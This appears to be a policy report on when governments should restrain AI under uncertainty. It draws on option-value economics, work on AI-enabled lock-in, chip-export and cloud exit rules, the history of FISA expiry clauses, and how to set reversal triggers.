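Federal pre-emption concentrates authority within one country by stopping American states from enforcing their own laws on a subject. Its supporters want to spare companies fifty sets of AI rules, and they have a point that a national rule is easier to correct, since Congress can change it with one law instead of fifty legislatures having to act. But a bill to restore the states' powers would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. After repeal, suspended state laws could generally take effect again, but a state that had never written a law or hired inspectors would have to start from nothing.

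Congress has so far been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a pre-emption bill. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and no broad pre-emption act appears to have passed by autumn 2026.

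How hard a federal AI law would be to undo would depend largely on how Congress wrote it. A federal minimum standard would let states go further, so they would keep their regulators and their experience. A moratorium on state regulation with no federal standard would leave nobody regulating, and companies would plan their products and investments around the lack of rules.

### Could AI preserve an institution's goals for millions of years?

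The people who run these bodies retire, quarrel and change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove these sources of change. They use "lock-in" more broadly than this report does, to mean any moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Their examples of goals that an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, so the argument applies to restraint as well as tyranny.

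The claim is that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. It assumes that AGI exists and can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. The argument has three steps.

First, the institution has to preserve its goals exactly. A written constitution leaves gaps, but the institution could store an AI mind that had learned its founders' intentions and ask it about new cases. The stored data needn't decay, because errors in one copy can be corrected from the others. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping the copies in many places protects the data against fires and earthquakes.

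The institution also needs AI systems that will keep pursuing those goals. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but they think this institution would face an easier version of the problem. Human-level systems would be enough, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid its rivals to build anything better. To prevent the goals from drifting as the systems learn, it could regularly reset the systems to a tested state, or start fresh copies of the original mind to judge difficult cases. In the extreme, it could ban philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress so that no new questions arose.

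Last, the institution must survive outside threats. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of killing all humans or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of lasting a million years is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. They expect an AI institution to do much better, because the worst natural disasters kill mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI institution could run on nuclear power. Its loyal AI systems could also far outnumber people, which would let it watch everyone who might build a weapon or a rival institution.

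Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid and the second less certain. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by stagnating. Over trillions of years, they consider alien civilisations the most likely source of disruption.

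The doubts about the second step seem serious. Majority votes remove random errors, but copies of one AI system are likely to share its flaws. If a flaw gives every copy the same wrong answer in 1% of cases, a vote among 1,000 copies will still get those cases wrong. Testing could also miss a system that behaves badly only in situations the testers can't simulate. And an institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years must have an average failure risk of about one in ten million a year, which no trial of reasonable length could confirm.

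They also concede that they are unsure whether a world with such centralised power would be vulnerable to a single cyberattack, which is the wiretap problem on a much larger scale. They concede too that institutions which keep thinking about ethics might all reach similar conclusions. If that happened, only institutions that refused to keep thinking about ethics could preserve the values they started with.

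As a reason to oppose a treaty, this argument assumes a lot. An inspection agency with human staff and a budget that governments vote on every year is far from meeting those assumptions. The risk would matter if governments gave AI systems both the authority to interpret a ban and the force to uphold it. Even then, the founders could allow the ban to be changed in ways they chose, such as by a vote, while blocking all others.

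### MacAskill's estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this work in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that what people do now could have effects that persist over the very long run, even if it neither causes nor prevents extinction. Besides AI-enforced institutions, the mechanisms he thinks could make effects persist include immortal rulers, the ability to design the next generation's values, and the settlement of space, where whoever takes a star system first may be able to defend it indefinitely.

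He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. If there were only two possible futures, one good and one bad, each with a 50% chance, a fall of one-third would be like learning that the chance of the good one was 79%, or 21%. That would be a very large change for a single century, but it would leave much undecided.

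The figure is a personal judgement, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen, since they depend heavily on AI greatly speeding up technological progress. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that such an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over one in three. A reader of that summary asked whether several AI institutions with conflicting values would fight, so that something like natural selection decided the outcome. MacAskill's paper suggests that AI-enforced treaties or technology that makes defence much easier than attack might prevent this, but neither is certain to be available.

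Some of his mechanisms, such as a ruler who never ages, may also matter less than they seem to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing.

His most useful idea for judging a restraint measure is "lock-in escape velocity". A government that can secure its power for only ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty years, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose it has a 95% chance of surviving each term. If every term lasts ten years, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. If each term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms cover more than a million years, and its chance of surviving all of them is 42%.

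The point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to give governments good reasons for emergency powers, such as widespread surveillance to stop people from making biological weapons. The same surveillance would help a government stay in office. A law limiting it to ten years would protect the public only if somebody outside the government could still enforce the limit when the ten years ended.

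## How to decide when the threshold is not known

Restraining AI too early or too late may have effects that a government can't undo. A government that doesn't know where the threshold lies has to compare these two mistakes and ask what it could learn by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with decisions about forests and dams.

### What waiting to learn is worth

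Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a stretch of wild land when nobody can undo the development and people will know more later about what the wild land is worth. A planner who waits can use that later knowledge to make the decision, but one who builds now cannot. Arrow and Fisher called the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known its quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

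Both results mean that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will approve irreversible projects too readily. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admitted that he and generations of other analysts had done this.

Suppose a government must decide whether to permit an irreversible AI project, such as publishing the weights of a new model. Permitting it now yields $10 billion immediately. Later, there is an 80% chance that the project proves safe and yields another $20 billion, and a 20% chance that it proves harmful and causes a loss of $60 billion. If the government waits, it gives up the first $10 billion.

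| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if harmful (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 30 | −50 | 14 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then permit | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Never permit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 16 if the government then learns whether the project is safe, because it will go ahead only if it is. Deciding later without having learned anything has an expected value of 4, so the quasi-option value is 12. That exceeds the 10 lost by waiting, so waiting is better than permitting now by 2. An analyst who compares only the first and last rows will miss this and recommend permitting now.

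That margin depends on the government actually learning something. If the truth arrives in time with probability $q$, waiting is worth

$$16q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 12q,$$

which exceeds 14 only if $q$ is above 5/6. A government that thinks it has a 70% chance of finding out should permit the project now. The chance of harm matters too. Even if the government is certain to learn the truth, waiting wins only if the chance of harm is above one in six.

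The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, also makes the general point that delay gains nothing if nobody can find out what is unknown. A proposal to pause AI development should therefore explain who will try to find out what during the pause, and how likely they are to succeed in time.

### The link to investment

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a closely related theory for companies in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average after costs, so the company would build under a conventional analysis. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773.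 The company should therefore wait, even though the factory looks profitable today. The right to wait is worth the difference, $173.

Fisher argued that this value and the quasi-option value were the same. Two other economists later found a mistake in his proof, and he conceded that the two are equal only in special cases, as *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts. By the formulas in that paper, the AI project has a quasi-option value of 12, which is what the information is worth to a government that has already waited. Its Dixit–Pindyck option value is 2, which is what the right to wait adds to the best choice available without that right. Anyone quoting an option value should say which one they mean, especially because the OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" for the smaller one.

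There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that quasi-option value supported more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up an Iowa lake, by contrast, giving up the chance to learn for a year before committing accounted for more than 75% of what people would have paid. Nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI policy.

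### When restraint is irreversible too

Now suppose that waiting also causes a lasting loss of 3, perhaps because a research team breaks up and nobody can reassemble it. Waiting is then worth at most 13, so permitting the project is better even if the government is certain to learn the truth. Any lasting loss above 2 would reverse the decision.

Pindyck made this point about environmental policy in 2000. A policy to cut pollution sinks money into equipment that nobody can resell, which is a reason to wait, but pollution may also do damage that nobody can repair, which is a reason to adopt the policy now. We can tell which irreversibility matters more only by estimating the size of each. The OECD chapter describes the same conflict in climate policy, where delay may spare a government unnecessary spending, but warming continues in the meantime.

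Irreversibility can therefore count against either option. In the dispute over chip exports, chips that are sold may be impossible to recover, while a ban may permanently drive customers away. A government has to estimate both losses and how likely each is to be permanent.

### When learning favours going ahead

Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on the assumption that information comes with time whether or not anybody develops the land, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called "independent learning". In their model, the decision was also all or nothing, so information was useless to someone who had already built.

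Relaxing the second assumption can change the answer. Suppose the government can shut down a harmful project once it learns the truth, which cuts the later loss from 60 to 20. Permitting now is then worth $14 + 8q$. Waiting is still worth $4 + 12q$, which is lower for every $q$ from 0 to 1. Suppose also that a project already under way could expand if it proved safe and earn 30 instead of 20, but a project started later could not. Permitting now is then worth $14 + 16q$, so a higher chance of learning strengthens the case for going ahead.

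Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that, as a general condition, the prospect of better information favours caution if the information is worth more to someone who waited than to someone who went ahead. Between the first and last versions of the example, the value of the information after permitting rises from nothing to 16, while its value after waiting is still 12.

Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich studied choices of degree, such as how much to pollute before scientists know how harmful the pollution is. People who expect to learn more have a reason to pollute less now, so that they have room to respond to bad news. But they can also expect to respond better later, so they need a smaller safety margin today. In a standard version of the model Gollier and Treich developed with Bruno Jullien, the first effect is stronger only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how much people dislike risk,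 is below one. Economists often use values of one or more, so the prospect of scientific progress can justify less caution today, even if everyone agrees that the danger is real.

### Economic models of AI adoption

In the best-known model that applies these ideas to AI, adoption should start very slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the better the technology is by then, the more damage it does.

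Society learns by waiting. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each quiet year makes a disaster less likely. After $t$ years without one, the chance that it is still to come is

$$\mu(t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-0.05t}}{0.2\,e^{-0.05t} + 0.8},$$

which is 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. They assume that half the sectors that have switched would be stuck after a disaster, and that the damage in each sector would be one to five times its output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If it improves by 3.8%, the plan takes almost 60.

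In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because faster progress makes a disaster more damaging and partly because of discounting, which counts future money for less than present money. They discount at 4% a year. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 3.8% then has a present value of $1/(0.04-0.038) = 500$, compared with only 71 if it grows by 2.6%. At a discount rate of 5%, the two values would be 83 and 42, a twofold difference instead of a sevenfold one. The delay in the example is therefore very long partly because the growth rate almost equals the discount rate.

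The result also requires large damages. If a disaster would do less damage in a sector than the value the new technology produces there, faster progress is a reason for faster adoption, although a gradual start is still best. Acemoglu and Lensman say that they ignore risk aversion, that they assume regulation can't prevent the misuse itself, and that there is huge uncertainty about the inputs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that estimates of what society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe are extremely sensitive to risk aversion.

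One conclusion depends less on the exact numbers. Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the sectors where it harms society most may be the ones where it harms the companies using it least. A general tax can't correct the order, but a government could by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, provided it knows which sectors those are.

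Gans (2024) raises the main objection in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and examines the opposite case, in which society discovers harms only through use, so slower adoption means slower learning.

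Suppose that using AI everywhere produces a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also causes damage of 3 in each if it is harmful. Without learning, a government should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one-third. If the government can learn from full adoption and withdraw AI after the first period, then in Gans's model it should adopt at any chance of harm below one-half, ignoring discounting. It could rationally accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful.

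The best policy in the model is more cautious when adoption is irreversible. At a 30% chance of harm, it is best to adopt AI fully at once if adoption is reversible, but to start at about 58% of full adoption if the government can't withdraw AI from wherever it is already in use. That is still far faster than the 40 or 60 years in the earlier model, although both models include irreversible adoption.

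How much a delay can teach therefore depends on how people learn about the particular harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps somebody make a known pathogen, so a delay before release could be informative. Laboratory tests can't show what a decade of AI tutoring does to schoolchildren, though a small trial could reveal part of the answer. Companies face a similar choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a company that only waits keeps its options but gains no experience of its own, while a company that runs a pilot gains experience without fully committing.

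In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow both kinds of learning at once. They study a regulator who can't see everything the company knows and suspects that it ignores some of the harm. They propose that the regulator cap how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, and revise the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself. A company that scales up more slowly than the cap allows has private reasons for caution, and the regulator benefits from that caution too.

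Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they consider. Under some further assumptions, this policy is also the only such policy that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. However, the regulator still needs an initial probability that the technology is harmful, and the company has to start from the same one. The regulator also needs to measure the scale of the technology, which is hard when capabilities depend on methods as well as compute.

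Time can also help people reduce the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

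In Gan's numerical scenario, the final model's risk without protection would be about 57 times the acceptable level, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if the developer devotes all its compute to it. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the year's delay brings the time available to 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both reduce the risk enough and stay within those 30 months.

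In one policy that Gan examines, the developer does only safety research for a period, then repeats the development it would otherwise have done. At the lowest productivity at which this policy works, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% on the scenario's full-speed path. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. These figures are estimates, not measurements, because Gan took the main inputs from the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. They still show why it matters what a developer does during a pause, since one that stops and does no safety research gets none of this protection.

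### Deciding without agreed probabilities

All these calculations require a probability of harm. Serious people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from well under 1% to well over 50%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. A government that accepts none of these estimates needs another way to choose.

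One option is to follow the precautionary principle, which Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. The article applies the principle to the open letter of March 2023. In that letter, more than 1,000 researchers and executives, including Acemoglu, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, but no pause followed.

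The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 for a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people should give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes when they can't reverse the consequences. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) cites Jonas alongside Arrow and Fisher and concludes that optimisation is the wrong approach when errors are unbounded and unrecoverable. Arrow and Fisher's work doesn't support that conclusion, because they still choose the option with the highest expected value. They differ from a conventional analyst only in counting "wait and see" as an option.

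The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle for forbidding every option. In the example, permitting the project might cause a loss of 60, and waiting might cause a lasting loss of 3. A rule against any step that could do irreversible harm prohibits both. He argues that people usually avoid this problem by noticing only some of the risks. For example, someone may vividly imagine an AI disaster and overlook the patients who would die while a medical tool was delayed, or the other way round.

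Sunstein proposed narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). For irreversible harm, a government should be willing to pay a premium to keep its options open, as an investor does for a financial option. For catastrophic harm, it should consider the worst case closely, even if the probability is unknown. In both cases it still has to consider what the precaution costs and what dangers it creates. These principles avoid the paralysis, but they don't determine how large the premium should be.

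Another approach is to minimise the largest regret. Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded had the government known the truth. The table uses the figures from the example and assumes that a government learns the truth if it waits.

| Choice | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 0 | 50 | 50 |
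| Wait, then decide | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Never permit | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting has the lowest maximum regret, and this comparison doesn't require agreement on a probability. If waiting causes a lasting loss of 3, its maximum regret rises to 13, which is still the lowest, although permitting has the higher expected value. The loss would have to exceed 40 before permitting had a lower maximum regret than waiting. If the government waits and learns nothing, minimising maximum regret means refusing the project, with a regret of 30 if it was safe, whereas maximising expected value means permitting it.

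The rule has serious weaknesses. It treats a far-fetched outcome exactly like a likely one, so whoever lists the possible outcomes can largely decide the result. Its recommendation can also change when an option that nobody would take is added. For example, the new option might be a crash programme that would yield 80 if AI is safe and lose 200 if it is harmful. The rule rejects the programme because its largest regret is 200. But the programme's possible gain of 80 raises the largest regret of waiting to 60, while that of permitting now stays at 50, so the rule then recommends permitting now.

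Minimising regret is probably most useful as a check on a calculation that uses probabilities. If both methods lead to the same choice, the dispute over probabilities matters less. If they lead to different choices, as they do when waiting causes a lasting loss of 3, the decision depends on how much weight the government gives to the worst case, and the government should say so openly.

### Is it cheap to act early?

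Barnett supports his advice to act early by arguing that his five proposals would impose "relatively small costs today". They are to track existing AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require developers to report what their models can do, and start talks between rival states, especially the United States and China. Like Sunstein's premium, these measures would preserve the option of restraining AI development without halting it.

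Barnett gives no estimate of the costs, so it is worth asking how small they would have to be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments will one day want to restrain AI and be willing to do it, and a 20% chance that the measures then make the difference between success and failure. If restraint would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, the option is worth

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$10\text{ billion}.$$

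Any set of measures that costs less than this is worth buying at some point, but not necessarily now. A government cannot recover the money once it has spent it, and next year's research might show that nobody needs the option.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the threshold passes unnoticed during the next year, after which the measures are useless. Suppose the option is worth either $20 billion or nothing, with equal probability, and the year's research might reveal which. If the measures cost $4 billion, buying them now is worth $6 billion on average. Waiting is worth $7 billion if the research succeeds and $5 billion if it doesn't, so waiting is better only if the research has a more than even chance of success. If the measures cost less than $2 billion, buying now is better even if the research is certain to succeed. That limit rises to $6 billion if the chance of passing the threshold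 within the year is 30%.

Barnett's argument therefore works well for measures that cost a small fraction of what the option is worth. For more expensive measures, it depends on his claim that governments are unlikely to get a clear answer in time. He offers some support for this claim, noting that AI benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that nobody can reliably translate a benchmark score into a level of risk.

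People who think the danger is overstated will reject the 5%. If the chance is 0.1%, the option is worth only $200 million, and most of the argument about timing becomes irrelevant. Gans points out that the harms behind many recent calls for regulation, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, resemble earlier worries about computers and the internet, and that there is already evidence of AI's benefits. This is a fair challenge to rules about everyday AI, but a weaker one to Barnett, who is concerned about much more dangerous systems that may not exist yet.

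The 5% also has to account for the government's willingness to act. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites management research warning that a staged decision is a real option only if somebody has a credible right to use it and will make a meaningful choice later. If society has become so dependent on AI that no government would restrain it, knowing where every chip is will not help much.

Others think the harm is greater than Barnett suggests. Even the prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to stop AI's spread concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less resilient. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever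 view of AI turns out to be right.

That objection applies to some of Barnett's measures much more than others. He suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing from large cloud companies. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also give those companies more customers and more influence, and he lists their influence as a threat to restraint. Controls on chip-making equipment reduce exporters' sales and, like the controls on chips, may have effects that outlast repeal. Any decision on these measures has to weigh such lasting effects as well as the money.

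Reporting requirements are easier to defend. Barnett recommends incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support both as ways for governments to collect better evidence about AI's risks. Such measures raise the chance of learning in time whether the danger is real, which improves later decisions either way.

If the sceptic's figure of $200 million is right and the other assumptions stay the same, any measure that costs less than $40 million is worth adopting immediately. A reporting rule for the dozen or so companies that train the largest models might cost less than that. A ban on selling chips to small buyers almost certainly would not, so to justify one, a government would need a view of the danger closer to Barnett's.

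## How to keep a choice reversible and when to trigger a reversal

Company reports may help a government learn that it should reverse a choice, but the government also needs a way to reverse it. Most ways of keeping a choice reversible work only if someone arranges them in advance. Pendleton and colleagues argue that now is a good time to do this for critical infrastructure, because AI investment has enough momentum to continue despite the extra cost.

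| Way of keeping a choice open | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rent out compute instead of selling chips | Sales to buyers who insist on owning | The customer finishes its model and copies it out first |
| Approve a project in stages | Later revenue, and buildings that stand partly empty | The first stage is already big enough to do the harm |
| Set an expiry date | Uncertainty for investors, and a political fight at each date | Legislators renew out of habit, or old permits outlive the law |
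| Set money aside for removal | Capital that earns little for years | The fund is too small, or somebody spends it on something else |
| Write an exit plan and keep data portable | Staff time, and features that only one supplier offers | Nobody has tried the plan, or the replacement behaves differently |
| Maintain an alternative | A second supplier, or staff who work more slowly | The alternative can't grow fast enough to take the full load |
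| Rehearse the reversal | Lost output during the rehearsal | The real event lasts longer or affects everyone at once |

### Rentals, stages and removal funds

A rental preserves more control when the notice period is short. The 100,000 chips in the hypothetical sale could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in 29 days. If the same chips were rented on 90 days' notice, a customer could complete three such runs after receiving notice. The owner therefore needs a right to suspend the service before any dispute is resolved. Customers will want a lower price in return for this uncertainty.

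Barnett would give sold chips a similar property by making them work only while they can securely prove their location. A chip moved without permission would then stop working. This is close to the remote off switch described earlier and carries the same dangers.

Staged approval gives the exporter less time than it seems to if the first stage is large. Suppose the exporter ships 25,000 chips every 60 days instead of all 100,000 at once. The buyer then finishes the run on day 88 instead of day 29, and the exporter has one chance to reconsider before then, on day 60. But refusing the second batch only delays the model until day 116, because the first batch can finish the run alone. A first batch of 5,000 chips would need 19 months to finish it alone. Shipping in four equal batches would delay about $1.2 billion of the buyer's income, if each chip earns about $4,000 a month, as the earlier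 data-centre example implies.

A removal fund shortens the lead time because the money is already set aside, whereas American carriers removing Huawei equipment had to wait for the legislature to provide it. But an early reversal may come before the fund has enough money. If a ministry expects removal to cost $60 million and saves $10 million a year, it has $20 million after two years. If the estimate also grows 2.7-fold, as the American one did, the fund covers only about an eighth of the cost. A bank or insurer could guarantee the full estimated amount from the first day, but the guarantee would still fall short if the estimate were too low.

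### Expiry clauses and American surveillance powers

An expiry clause ends a law or permit on a set date unless somebody renews it, so the people who want to keep it must win a majority. The United States has attached such clauses to its most disputed surveillance powers since 2001.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress made it easier to tap suspects who change phones and to demand business records. Both powers were set to expire on 31 December 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists eight extensions, some of a few weeks or months and others of about four years. The powers lapsed on 15 March 2020, more than 14 years after the original expiry date, but officials could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

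The expiration dates did give critics a chance to limit the power when they had new evidence. In 2013, leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, it lapsed for a day before Congress restored it with new limits.

Section 702 allows agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a separate court order for each target. It grew out of a 2007 law that Congress set to expire after 180 days. That law lapsed in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with section 702, which lasted almost 18 years. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal set a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law. In 2024, Congress banned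 the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also extended the power to cover drug trafficking and let the government order more kinds of company to help.

The clause finally took effect in 2026. With the law due to expire on 20 April, the House blocked a five-year renewal and an 18-month one, and Congress passed a ten-day extension instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress then added 45 days, as KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported. On 11 June, the House rejected a further short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* explains that Democrats had refused to support that extension while Bill Pulte was acting director of national intelligence.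 The final vote therefore depended partly on who held that office, although privacy concerns had defeated the longer renewals.

The surveillance continued anyway. Under a transition clause described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders stay in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center, which campaigns for limits on surveillance, calculates that the authority lasts until March 2027. The centre adds that when Yahoo refused to comply during the gap in 2008, the court ordered it to. In November, the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to a report by The Intercept relayed in Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

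A legislature that wants an AI permit to end on a certain date should therefore set an end date for everything done under it, including contracts signed the week before the permit expires. It should also make sure legislators have the evidence when they vote. The government had until 13 September to publish or summarise the March ruling, which reportedly criticised FBI search tools, but had done neither by 27 October.

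These powers have unusually strong defenders, so other expiry clauses may lead to repeal more often. The record is still a reason to be wary of putting expiry clauses on restraints. If a law that tracks AI chips lapses for six months over an unrelated dispute, companies may ship hundreds of thousands of chips that nobody can find afterwards. An expiry clause suits a measure whose accidental lapse is easy to repair. Other measures are safer if they fall back to a weaker version, as section 702 will. When the existing orders under that section run out, agencies can still seek a court order for each target under the older law.

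### Exit plans under EU law

Since 17 January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms such as banks and insurers to have an exit strategy for every outside IT service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan. The contract must also include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

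A firm needs to know which services it uses before it can plan how to leave them, and many firms struggled even to list their suppliers. In a trial run by EU supervisors in 2024, only 6.5% of almost 1,000 firms' registers of IT contracts passed all 116 data checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. In November 2025, the supervisors named the first 19 critical suppliers for direct oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but no specialist AI developer. There is little public evidence yet on whether large banks could carry out their exit plans.

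The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, limits how long a cloud provider can delay a customer who wants to leave, in any industry. The provider can require at most two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move, so the legal part of the lead time is about three months. If the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it can take up to seven months to complete the move, for a total of nine. It can charge for the cost of switching only until 12 January 2027.

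Leaving can still be expensive, because the ban on switching charges doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. The right to take data away also excludes the provider's trade secrets, which would normally include the weights of a proprietary model. A hospital that needs six months to test a replacement on its own X-rays must add that time to the three months, unless it tests in advance. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting many custom-made services from most of the switching rules if the contract was signed by 12 September that year.

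A second supplier can shorten the lead time further. Suppose a bank gives a second supplier 10% of its work, and that supplier can expand by half each month. It would need almost six months to take over everything, or three if it started with 30%. If it charges 20% more than the main supplier, a 10% share adds 2% to what the bank would pay the main supplier alone, and a 30% share adds 6%. The extra 4% would shorten an emergency by almost three months, which is probably worth it for payments but not for marketing emails.

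### How to set a trigger

A trigger is an observable event that the parties agree in advance will start a reversal. It has to occur at least one lead time before the closing date. Someone other than the party it binds must be able to observe it, because that party often benefits from ignoring it. The agreement also has to name who acts, or each official can wait for another to do so.

Outsiders can't observe much about an AI system in development without access to the developer. Barnett suggests outside audits, interviews with staff and resident inspectors modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He recommends that governments act before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. No benchmark reliably marks that point, so a trigger based on a benchmark needs a wide margin.

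Dependence on a service is easier to measure. Imagine a benefits agency that switches off its AI system for the first week of every quarter while outside auditors count the claims that staff complete. In January 2027, they complete 90% of the normal number, and this share falls by one percentage point a month. Below 70%, the agency could no longer pay urgent claims while it rebuilt its skills. The closing date is therefore 1 September 2028, when the share would reach 70%.

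Hiring and training take nine months, which is the lead time. The agency's director needs a month to decide, and up to three months can pass between the moment the share crosses the trigger level and the next reading. The trigger level is therefore

$$70 + 1 \times (9 + 1 + 3) = 83\%.$$

The readings are 87% in April, 84% in July and 81% in October, when the trigger fires. The director has to decide by 1 November 2027, and the new staff are ready by 1 August 2028, a month before the closing date. If the agency had not allowed for the gap between readings and had set the trigger at 80%, the trigger would have fired in January 2028 and the staff would have been ready in November, two months too late.

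Real readings are noisy because some weeks bring harder claims or more sick leave. Suppose the standard error is 3 points, a false alarm costs £2 million in unnecessary hiring, and missing a real decline costs £30 million more than acting in time. The agency could raise the trigger to 86% to reduce the risk of a miss.

| Trigger level | Chance of a false alarm in a year if skills are steady at 90% | Expected cost | Chance of missing the October deadline if skills are falling | Expected cost |
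|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 4% | £0.08 million | 14% | £4.3 million |
| 86% | 32% | £0.6 million | 0.7% | £0.2 million |

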